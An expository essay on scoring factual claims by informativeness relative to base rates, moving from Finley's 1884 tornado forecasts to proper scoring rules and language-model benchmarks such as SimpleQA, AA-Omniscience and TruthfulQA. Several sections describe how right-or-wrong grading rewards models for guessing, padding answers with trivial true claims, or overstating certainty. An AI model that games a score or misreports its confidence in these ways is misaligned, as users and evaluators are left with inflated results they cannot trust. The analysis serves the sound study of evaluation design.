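# Scoring AI claims by informativeness relative to base rates

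## Why a true claim can deserve little credit

People who test a forecaster, a monitoring system or a language model tend to start by counting how often the output is right. This count is misleading when some of the outputs were almost certain to be right before anyone produced them. Scoring claims by their informativeness relative to base rates is an attempt to correct for this. It gives a true statement more credit the less likely it looked beforehand, and almost none if anybody could safely have made it. Meteorologists ran into the same problem in 1884 with a set of tornado forecasts.

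### Finley's tornadoes

John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent March, April and May of 1884 forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he marked each district as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours, and later checked the forecasts against reports from the ground. In July he published success rates that generally exceeded 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

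| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time without looking at a weather map would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. But that person would have missed every tornado, so it would be odd to call them the better forecaster. Finley caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and when he forecast a tornado, one followed 28% of the time, compared with 1.8% of the time across all forecasts.

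Critics replied within weeks. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) reprints a letter to *Science* in which a writer who signed only as "G" pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. G wanted to measure the expert by how much he outscored such a person. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert (Beh suspects he was also G, though nobody has shown it) blamed the practice of treating forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. He proposed subtracting the hits expected by chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about two would have been correct, so roughly 26 of his 28 hits count as skill.

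Other critics proposed different remedies. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the forecasts as a mixture of answers from an infallible witness and an ignorant one, and solved for the infallible witness's share. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle offered another formula. The proposals gave Finley's table scores ranging from 0.14 to 0.52. In Germany, Köppen doubted that any single number could express a forecast's worth. The critics agreed on what was wrong with Finley's percentage but never settled on a replacement.

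### The same trap in AI

Researchers often test the factuality of a language model's long answers by splitting each answer into small claims and checking each one against a source. The usual score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of the tornado problem. A model asked for a biography of Joe Biden can write "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score.

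The problem is worse for monitoring systems, because the events they look for can be far rarer than tornadoes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that labels every message "no problem" would therefore be right about 99.99% of the time without finding anyone. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially, but even if the true share were ten times higher, the detector would still be right about 99.9% of the time. It would be about as accurate on a problem studied in *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand.

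In forecasting, the third setting, a model that predicts every week that a given government will not fall in the next seven days will nearly always be right. Similarly, the meteorologists' website *Forecast verification* describes a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as having high quality but little value.

### Priors, surprisal and proper scores

A claim here is a statement that one can check as true or false, usually one piece of a longer answer. Its prior is the probability one gives it before seeing the system's output. One way to set a prior is to use the base rate, which is how often claims of that kind are true, or events of that kind happen, when one knows nothing particular about the case. The base rate for tornadoes in Finley's table is 51 in 2,803. But Hazen, one of the later critics whom Murphy discusses, contrasted the chance of a tornado on any day of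 the year with the chance on some fifty "special days" when tornadoes are very likely. Someone who can tell that today is one of those days should start from a much higher prior.

Surprisal turns a prior into an amount of information. It is the negative logarithm of the prior, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

| Prior | Surprisal if the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits |
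| 0.5 | −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit |
| 0.01 | −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64 bits |

Surprisals of independent claims add up, so one true claim with a prior of 0.01 carries as much information as about 458 independent true claims with priors of 0.99. In Finley's tornado forecasts, with the base rate as the prior, a correct "no tornado" carries about 0.026 bits and a correct "tornado" about 5.8. His 28 correct "tornado" forecasts total 162 bits, compared with 71 bits for his 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts.

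But surprisal alone is not a usable score, because any scheme that rewards surprise must also penalize error. A forecaster who predicted a tornado every time would have collected all 51 hits, worth 295 bits, and beaten Finley's total of 233 despite 2,752 false alarms.

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the rule for scoring probabilities can have a penalty for error built in. The Brier score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores as defined here, though some authors flip the sign.

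The logarithmic score and surprisal use the same formula, but the logarithmic score applies it to the forecaster's own probability and surprisal applies it to the prior. The logarithmic score also rises much more than the Brier score as a confident mistake becomes more extreme. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.980 and the logarithmic score is 6.6 bits. After a forecast of 0.001, the Brier score barely rises, to 0.998, while the logarithmic score rises to about 10 bits.

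Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was after exactly this in 1950, a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The proof takes two lines. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. Then

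expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*. So honesty is the unique best policy. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 expects a score of 0.24; one who believes 0.6 but rounds up to 1 expects 0.40. (The same pair of expected scores, 0.24 and 0.4, appears in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper behind a forecasting benchmark for language models, to show the Brier score separating a better forecaster from a worse one.)

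A proper score gives forecasters a reason to be honest about what they know, but it does not solve Finley's problem, because an honest forecaster who knows almost nothing can still score well when the event is rare. The leftover term *q*(1 − *q*) is also the Brier score of somebody who states the base rate every time, so weather forecasters use it as a benchmark, as in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026). It is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.0099 for one that happens 1% of the time. The second score looks very good but takes no knowledge beyond the base rate.

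### Truth, informativeness, specificity, importance

Much of the disagreement about scoring comes from confusing four properties of a claim. Truth depends on the claim and the world. Informativeness also depends on the prior. It is how much the claim, if true, narrows the possibilities that the prior left open. The condition "if true" matters because wild fabrications tend to have low prior probabilities. "Biden was born in Lisbon" is false but has high surprisal, so a score based only on surprisal would reward fabrication.

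More specific claims, meaning more precise or detailed ones, are often more informative. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so its prior can't be higher and its surprisal can't be lower. But this holds only when one claim implies the other. The latitude of Paris to one decimal place is specific, but it is uninformative to a reader with an atlas open. Finley's forecast of "tornado" carried almost six bits, even though it was vague about where in a large district the storm would strike. Clayton, another of the critics in Murphy's history, observed in 1889 that more specific forecasts are generally more valuable and succeed less often.

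A claim's importance is how much it matters to what somebody will do, and surprisal doesn't measure this. The exact order of heads and tails in twenty tosses of a fair coin carries 20 bits, but hardly anyone needs it. A pilot on an ordinary approach still wants to know that the landing gear is down, though the claim may carry only a thousandth of a bit. Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast might well justify a tornado warning, because a tornado can do so much more harm. Anyone who wants the score to reflect importance has to add it separately and decide for whom the claim is important.

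### What the positions disagree about

There are four main positions on how to give credit:

- Score correctness alone. Every true claim counts the same, and nobody has to defend a prior or a weight.
- Pay for information, in bits, according to how far the system's output improves on the prior.
- Keep the verdict of true or false, but weight each claim by its surprise, specificity or importance. Jiang and colleagues do this with surprise, measured against platitudes that hold for almost any subject of a biography, such as that the person exists or breathes.
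- Measure skill, which means comparing a forecaster's whole record with that of a reference forecast, such as the base rate or a market price. G's ignoramus is a reference forecast of this kind.

All but the first need a baseline, and it's not obvious where that should come from. Clayton complained that Gilbert had taken the frequency of tornadoes from the very months Finley was forecasting instead of from earlier records. The complaint is fair, since nobody in March 1884 could have known that the final count would be 51. A baseline is even harder to find for claims in a biography, because there are no records of how often sentences like "Biden is a human" turn out to be true. Jiang and colleagues have a trained language-inference model estimate the probability. Two evaluators with different estimates can agree on every fact in an answer and still disagree about how much credit it deserves.

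The other dispute is about training. A crude score may do little harm when it only describes a finished system, but a model trained on it will drift towards whatever it rewards. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested forecasters on 965 questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved "yes", so a model that always said "no" would have been right 71.5% of the time. Rather than train on accuracy, they trained copies of one language model on five different proper scores, each of which in theory gave the model the same reason to report its true probability. The copies still differed, more in how well their probabilities matched the observed frequencies than in overall accuracy. The main comparison rests on one training run per score, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise. But if scores that reward the same ideal forecast can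 produce different forecasters, larger differences seem likely between scores that reward different ideals, such as one that gives full credit for "Biden is a human" and one that gives almost none.

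## The case for scoring correctness alone

The main argument for scoring correctness alone is that test writers can choose questions worth asking and leave out trivial ones, such as whether Joe Biden is a human. Every right answer can then count the same, and nobody has to argue about priors.

Scoring correctness alone also gives full credit for near-certain claims that matter, like the one about the pilot's landing gear or a pharmacist's warning not to take sleeping tablets with alcohol. An evaluator who scores the warning in bits has to choose between the prior of most customers and that of a customer who hadn't heard it, a choice that counting correct answers avoids.

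### Getting the informativeness from the question

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called SimpleQA that works this way. The test contains 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. The question writers had to specify how precise the answer should be. They could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because both "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would be right. Instead, they had to ask "which city" or "which company", and to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date".

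A question like this determines how informative a correct answer will be. One asks for the day, month and year in which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold. Even someone who knew the year and picked a day at random would have only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the correct date carries at least 8.5 bits of information. The grader never has to calculate that. The question writers also kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which excluded most of the obvious facts.

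Grading takes little work and is easy to check. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 of these grades and disagreed with two. They estimated that about 3% of the questions had problems, such as ambiguity or conflicting reputable sources.

Because the questions and answers are public, outsiders could check that too. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, along with wrong reference answers and a bias towards certain topics. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, at one stage dropping 145 of the remaining 1,218 because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. That is 12%, well above the original estimate, but they had been favouring hard questions, which may have raised the figure because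 a question with a wrong answer key looks hard to every model. Priors would be much harder to audit this way. If one evaluator gives a claim a prior of 0.9 and another gives it 0.97, neither can look up the right value on a reference page.

SimpleQA Verified measures only what a model has memorized, since models with search tools score almost perfectly on it. It is still used as one of the factuality tests in *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models.

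### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Scoring correctness alone rewards guessing, a problem separate from that of obvious claims. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A random date then has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

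When only correctness is scored, abstaining always scores 0, and any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that signals when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The model that guesses gets the higher score on every test scored this way, although most people would rather use the other one.

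Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers want good results on popular benchmarks, and nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) made the same criticism of four widely used tests. On one of them, the four-option exam MMLU, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and an abstention earns 0.

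The proof shows the direction of the incentive, but how much of real models' guessing that incentive explains is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help, because the many benchmarks that reward guessing would outweigh them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives this some support. It found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

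### Charging for errors

The usual remedy keeps the verdict of right or wrong and makes a wrong answer cost more than silence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and an abstention earns 0. A model that has probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1). A penalty of 1 therefore tells the model to answer when it is more than 50% confident, a penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. With a penalty of one third, a blind guess among four options is worth exactly nothing. (Kalai and colleagues run the formula the other way, from threshold *t* to penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). Their 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

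The threshold applies to the model's confidence in its own answer, so the evaluator still doesn't need a base rate but does need to choose a penalty, *k*. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm that errors do, but they think this is impractical because the harm differs by application and user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary penalty as long as the instructions state it. Otherwise, a model that answers whenever it is 60% confident can't know whether it faces a penalty of 1, under which it will do well, or 3, under which it will do badly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the term "open rubric" for scoring with a stated penalty, and they want existing benchmarks to adopt it.

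SimpleQA's headline number handles errors less openly. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* abstentions,

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, where *p* is the chance of answering correctly, so it raises the score whenever *p* is greater than F/2. The problem is therefore worse than Wei and colleagues suggest when they warn that the F-score encourages guessing above 50% confidence. A model with an F-score of 28% gains from any guess that has better than a 14% chance of being right, and weaker models gain from guesses that are even less likely to be right. *Thomson* fairly describes abstention under this score as "neither free nor fatal",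 but how much it hurts the score depends on how good the model already is.

Two models in the results of Haas and colleagues show how much the F-score can hide:

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 |

The F-scores are practically the same, yet one model gave more than four times as many wrong answers as the other.

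*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the last column of that table as its headline score. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is a penalty of 1. When the test launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the most questions right, 39% each, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 36% right and a net score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

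That objection is much weaker now that the best models score far above zero. Around the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong.

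Neither of these two records is obviously better. On the same answers, Fable 5.1 would lead with any penalty below about 0.54, and Gemini 4 Carbon would lead with any higher one. Jackson and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a possible future penalty, which would put the two about level. The order at the top therefore depends on which penalty someone chooses, though readers can see that penalty and recalculate the scores with their own.

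Abstaining also harms users, which a score of zero does not reflect. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description of the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama declined more of the other questions and hallucinated on 30% of all questions, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7%. Most users would prefer Llama. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions in the same test, and users who needed those answers would have to look elsewhere.

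### TruthfulQA's two measures

An evaluator can report truth and informativeness separately instead of choosing how much weight to give each. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) did this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false. A model that replies "No comment" to everything is perfectly truthful by that standard, so they also had people judge whether each answer was informative.

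Informativeness here means roughly how well the answer addresses the question, with no prior involved. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model that replies "You smash a mirror" gets full marks for truth and none for informativeness. "I have no comment" gets 0.1 for informativeness on the same question, but 1.0 if the question is who won the 2032 presidential election, since nobody could know. False answers can be informative too, so "Watermelon seeds are poisonous" gets 0.7.

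The models are long obsolete, but their results show why the second measure was necessary:

| | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |

The "helpful" prompt instructed GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Truthfulness nearly tripled, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three points. Almost all of the improvement came from answers that gave the reader little or no information. On truthfulness alone, GPT-3 with this prompt looks no better than the smallest UnifiedQA model, which gave true and informative answers less than half as often.

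With two separate numbers, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many refusals are worth one error. But the two numbers don't give a ranking, and the obvious way to get one is to rank by the last column. That brings back the guessing problem, because the column counts both a false answer and a "no comment" to an answerable question as failures.

### When the model chooses what to say

Short-answer tests score more than truth, because they also require a level of detail that someone chose in advance. In an example from SimpleQA's grading instructions, a paper has 120,000 citations, and the true answer "more than 50k" counts as not attempted. In AA-Omniscience, "25" earns nothing when the reference answer is 24.8. A model that gives a NumPy version as "1.5" when the reference is "1.5.0" loses a point, though the grading instructions call the answer "correct but incomplete". *The Curious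 Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also has its grader mark "insufficiently specific" answers as wrong.

The choice of questions also depends on judgements about what is obvious. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Removing a question because most models know the answer relies on a judgement about base rates, made once per question instead of once per claim. I don't think this undermines the case for scoring correctness alone.

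 It is still far less work than setting a prior for every claim.

The position is weaker when the level of detail isn't fixed, as with the Biden biography, where a model can fill its answer with obvious claims. A penalty for errors discourages bluffing on short questions, but it makes this problem worse in long answers. With a penalty of 9, an interesting detail that the model is 85% sure of has an expected score of minus half a point, while "Biden is a human" still earns a full point.

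Kalai and colleagues built their framework around single factual questions. They suggest it could cover a biography by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, would pass only 36% of the time, while a one-line biography containing a single safe fact would nearly always pass. An evaluator could avoid this by asking 20 specific questions about the person instead. Those questions would test whether the model knows the facts, but not whether it would choose to include them in a biography. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that answer short questions accurately also write accurate long answers.

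## Paying for information gained over a prior

An evaluator who can't keep obvious claims out of an answer can assign each claim a prior probability and reward only the improvement over it. The method is easiest to understand when the answers are themselves probabilities, such as a doctor's estimate of each patient's chance of being ill. Statisticians and computer scientists needed several attempts to get it right, and two of the scores they published in the process reward people who know nothing about the case.

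### A reward that assumes even odds

In September 1951 the statistician I. J. Good gave a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, which came out the next year as *Rational Decisions* (1952). He wanted to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. For a question with two possible answers, his reward in bits is

1 + log₂ *p* if the forecaster's answer is right,

1 + log₂(1 − *p*) if it is wrong,

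where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to that answer. A forecaster who says 50% gets nothing either way. One who says 90% gains 0.85 bits when right and loses 2.32 when wrong, and the most anyone can earn is 1 bit, for being certain and right. Good thought of these amounts as fair fees, meaning the prices at which a bet has an expected value of zero. Without the added 1 and with the sign flipped, this is the logarithmic score, which also goes by the name "ignorance", as *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) explains.

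The added 1 contains a hidden prior. Since log₂ ½ is −1, the reward for a right answer equals log₂(*p*/½), which compares the forecaster with somebody who thinks both answers equally likely. Hope and Korb (2004), in *A Bayesian Metric for Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms*, show what goes wrong when the answers aren't equally likely. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a lazy expert tells every patient "no disease, 90% sure" without examining anyone. The expert's average reward is

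0.9 × (1 + log₂ 0.9) + 0.1 × (1 + log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits per patient.

That is more than half the maximum score for providing no information. With a disease that affects 1% of patients, the same strategy scores 0.92 bits, so the score rises as the task gets easier.

The flaw doesn't change how doctors who see the same patients rank against each other, because they all get the same undeserved bonus. It matters when someone compares doctors who treat different diseases, or wants to know whether a doctor is worth paying at all. Good's formula also fails when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, gives 40% to a class with a prior of 5%. If that class is correct, the classifier has given the right answer eight times its prior probability, but Good's formula gives it a score of −0.32 bits because 40% is less than half.

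### How a bounded penalty rewards bluffing

In *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance*, Kononenko and Bratko (1991) sought a score that removed the influence of the priors, so that people could compare classifiers across tasks and with human experts. Suppose one classifier is right 77% of the time on a task where one class has a prior of 80%, and another is right 44% of the time among 22 classes, the largest of which has a prior of 25%. The first is more accurate but would have done better by naming the most common class every time, while the second beats that strategy by 19 percentage points.

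Their score depends only on the class that turns out to be true. Call its prior π and the probability the classifier gave it *p*. If *p* is at least π, the answer was useful and earns

log₂(*p*/π).

If *p* is below π, the answer was misleading and loses

log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − π)).

Suppose a doctor tells a patient there is a 40% chance of disease when the prior is 10%. If the patient is ill, the doctor gains log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. If the patient is healthy, the doctor lowered the probability of the true class from 90% to 60%, which raised the probability of the wrong class from 10% to 40%, so the doctor loses log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits.

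Kononenko and Bratko held that a certain answer that proves right should cancel out a certain answer that proves wrong, so with two equally likely classes, the first earns 1 bit and the second loses 1 bit. This has some appeal because one confident mistake can't wipe out a long record of good answers. Someone who guesses coin tosses with complete confidence also ends up near zero, which seems about right.

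But the matching makes the score improper. Suppose there are two classes with priors of ½, and a forecaster believes one of them has probability *r*, which is more than ½. The forecaster reports *p*, also more than ½. If that class is the true one, the forecaster gains log₂(2*p*). If the other class is true, its reported probability was 1 − *p*, and the formula for misleading answers gives a loss of log₂(2*p*). The expected score is therefore

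*r* log₂(2*p*) − (1 − *r*) log₂(2*p*) = (2*r* − 1) log₂(2*p*).

The first factor is positive and doesn't depend on the report. The second grows until *p* reaches 1, and reports below ½ have a negative expected score, so claiming certainty is the best policy however weak the belief. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects about 0.05 bits from reporting 0.6 and 0.2 bits from reporting 1.

With unequal priors the calculation is the same, except that *p*/π replaces 2*p*. The lazy expert who says "90% sure" now scores zero, as Kononenko and Bratko intended. But an expert who knows just as little and tells every patient "certainly healthy" gains 0.152 bits on 90% of patients and loses 0.152 on the other 10%, for an average of 0.12 bits. A doctor who has good reason to put a patient's risk at 40% instead of 10% expects to score 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 bits by reporting it. The doctor would score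 better by telling the patient they are certainly healthy, even though most patients would want to know that their risk had quadrupled.

With many classes, the gains and losses from blind guessing no longer cancel. If 22 classes are equally likely, a blind guess made with full confidence gains 4.46 bits when right and loses 0.07 when wrong. It is right once in 22 tries, so it gains 0.14 bits on average.

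A score can limit the penalty and still be proper, as the Brier score does. But with three or more classes, a proper score that depends only on the probability given to the true class has to be logarithmic, which has no limit. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved it half a century earlier, and shows that it holds without one of their technical assumptions. Kononenko and Bratko's score depends only on the true class, so with that many classes, no other bounded formula of that kind could have made it proper. A bounded proper score would also have to use the probabilities given to the false classes, as the Brier score does.

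### Paying nothing for the prior

Hope and Korb needed two attempts to repair the score. They found that the first, in *Bayesian information reward* (2002), often reversed the rankings that accuracy gave to popular learning algorithms. They dropped it after their colleague David Dowe pointed out that it didn't give its highest reward to perfectly calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and so on.

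Their 2004 version takes a log ratio for every class. For class *i*, with prior π*ᵢ* and reported probability *pᵢ*, the ratio is

log₂(*pᵢ*/π*ᵢ*) if class *i* is the true one,

log₂((1 − *pᵢ*)/(1 − π*ᵢ*)) if it is not,

and the reward is the average over all the classes. A forecaster who repeats the prior makes every ratio equal to 1 and every logarithm equal to 0, so the lazy expert earns exactly nothing.

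With two classes, both terms come to the same number, and the reward is simply log₂(*p*/π) for the true class. If the priors are also equal, it is Good's reward again. To see that it is proper, write out what a forecaster with belief *r* expects from reporting *p*:

[*r* log₂ *p* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *p*)] − [*r* log₂ π + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − π)].

The forecaster can't affect the second bracket. The slope of the first is zero when *r*/*p* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*), which happens only at *p* = *r*, so honest reporting is best. The prior changes the forecaster's score but not what the forecaster should say. With more classes, the same argument applies to each class separately, because each term scores the forecast of whether that class is the true one. In *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions*, Lad and Sanfilippo (2018) study the same sum without the priors and call it the "total log score".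 They note that it stays proper if one keeps only the term for the true class, or only the terms for the others.

A third doctor makes the differences between the scores easier to see. This one gives every patient a test. One patient in five tests positive, and 40% of those are ill. Of the patients who test negative, 2.5% are ill. Overall, 10% of patients are ill, as before, and the doctor reports the two risks honestly. The table gives each doctor's average per patient, in bits apart from accuracy:

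| What the doctor tells patients | Accuracy | Good | Kononenko and Bratko | Hope and Korb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90% healthy", to everyone | 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| "Certainly healthy", to everyone | 90% | −∞ | 0.122 | −∞ |
| A risk of 40% or 2.5%, from the test | 90% | 0.671 | 0.008 | 0.140 |

Accuracy, meaning how often the more likely diagnosis is correct, is the same for all three doctors, because even a patient who tests positive is more likely to be healthy than ill. Under Kononenko and Bratko's score, the bluffing doctor scores far higher than the one who used the test. Using the test adds 0.14 bits per patient under both Good's reward and Hope and Korb's, but only Hope and Korb's gives the doctor who did nothing a score of zero.

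Hope and Korb used that zero point in an experiment with simulated data. They built 40 random models of each of three types and scored four learning algorithms on 1,000 cases from each model. On the hardest type, after 50 training cases, the average rewards ran from −0.28 to −0.01. All four algorithms had done worse than someone who just stated how common each class was. After 5,000 cases the averages were between 0.06 and 0.11. An accuracy figure wouldn't have shown where useless ended and useful began. Hope and Korb did take their priors from the test cases themselves, though, so an algorithm with 50 training cases was competing against frequencies it had no way of knowing. (Clayton had made the same complaint about Gilbert's tornado score.)

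### Scoring the classes that turned out to be false

Hope and Korb include the other classes because a forecaster could otherwise spread the remaining probability badly without penalty. They compare the forecaster to a bookmaker, who must take bets for and against every outcome and can lose money on any wrong price. Niall MacKay (2025) takes the opposite view in *Who has the best probabilities?*, where he writes that it seems unfair for the Brier score to judge the probabilities of things that didn't happen.

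His example is an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 55% to a Brazilian win, 45% to a draw and 0% to a loss. Suppose a second gives 54%, 23% and 23%, and Brazil wins. With equal priors, Hope and Korb's reward is 0.34 bits for the first forecaster and 0.37 for the second, because the second spread the remaining probability evenly. A log ratio for the true outcome alone would score the first forecaster higher, with 0.72 bits against 0.70.

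I would use only the true outcome's log ratio if the aim is to compare tasks, as it was for Kononenko and Bratko. Averaging over the classes lowers the score when there are many of them. A perfect forecaster scores 1 bit per case with two equally likely classes but only 0.27 bits with 22, although picking the right class is then harder. Using only the true outcome's log ratio gives 4.46 bits in the 22-class case.

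The plain log ratio also gives the same total when a forecaster splits a forecast into steps. Suppose the prior for rain tomorrow is 50%, and the prior for heavy rain, given that it rains, is 20%. A forecaster says 80% and 50%. If heavy rain falls, the first step scores log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68 bits and the second log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits, for a total of 2 bits. A single forecast of heavy rain, with a prior of 10% and a stated probability of 40%, also scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. So a forecaster can't score more by splitting one claim into several, as long as the evaluator updates the prior after each piece. For a claim that can only be true or false, the dispute disappears, because with two classes the average equals the plain log ratio.

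### The price of a confident mistake

Hope and Korb's reward is proper, but it has no lower limit. With a prior of ½, the two ways of charging for a mistake compare like this, in bits:

| Probability given to the answer | If right, both scores | If wrong, Kononenko and Bratko | If wrong, Hope and Korb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.26 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.85 | −0.85 | −2.32 |
| 0.99 | +0.99 | −0.99 | −5.64 |
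| 0.999 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −8.97 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −∞ |

Hope and Korb regard the infinite loss as a consequence of measuring information at all. When a prediction made with certainty comes true, it removes only the uncertainty that was there, which is finite. If it fails, it gave the true outcome zero probability, and no finite number of bits can offset that error.

MacKay gives a more practical reason, from gambling. Suppose someone offers to double your stake on heads and keep it on tails, and you know the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If you bet everything on each toss, the first tails bankrupts you. If you bet a fraction *f* of your money, heads multiplies your money by 1 + *f* and tails by 1 − *f*. The fraction that makes your money grow fastest in the long run is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of heads, which is 20% here. This is Kelly betting, named after a Bell Labs engineer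 who rediscovered it in the 1950s.

If you bet that fraction, heads multiplies your money by 2*p* and tails by 2(1 − *p*). These multipliers are the forecaster's probabilities divided by the prior of ½ that the bookmaker's odds imply, so the log ratio is the number of times your money doubles. At 60% you gain 0.029 bits per toss on average, and if 60 of 100 tosses land heads, you finish with about seven and a half times the money you started with. Kononenko and Bratko's score gave a forecaster with the same 60% belief a reason to claim certainty, which is equivalent to betting everything.

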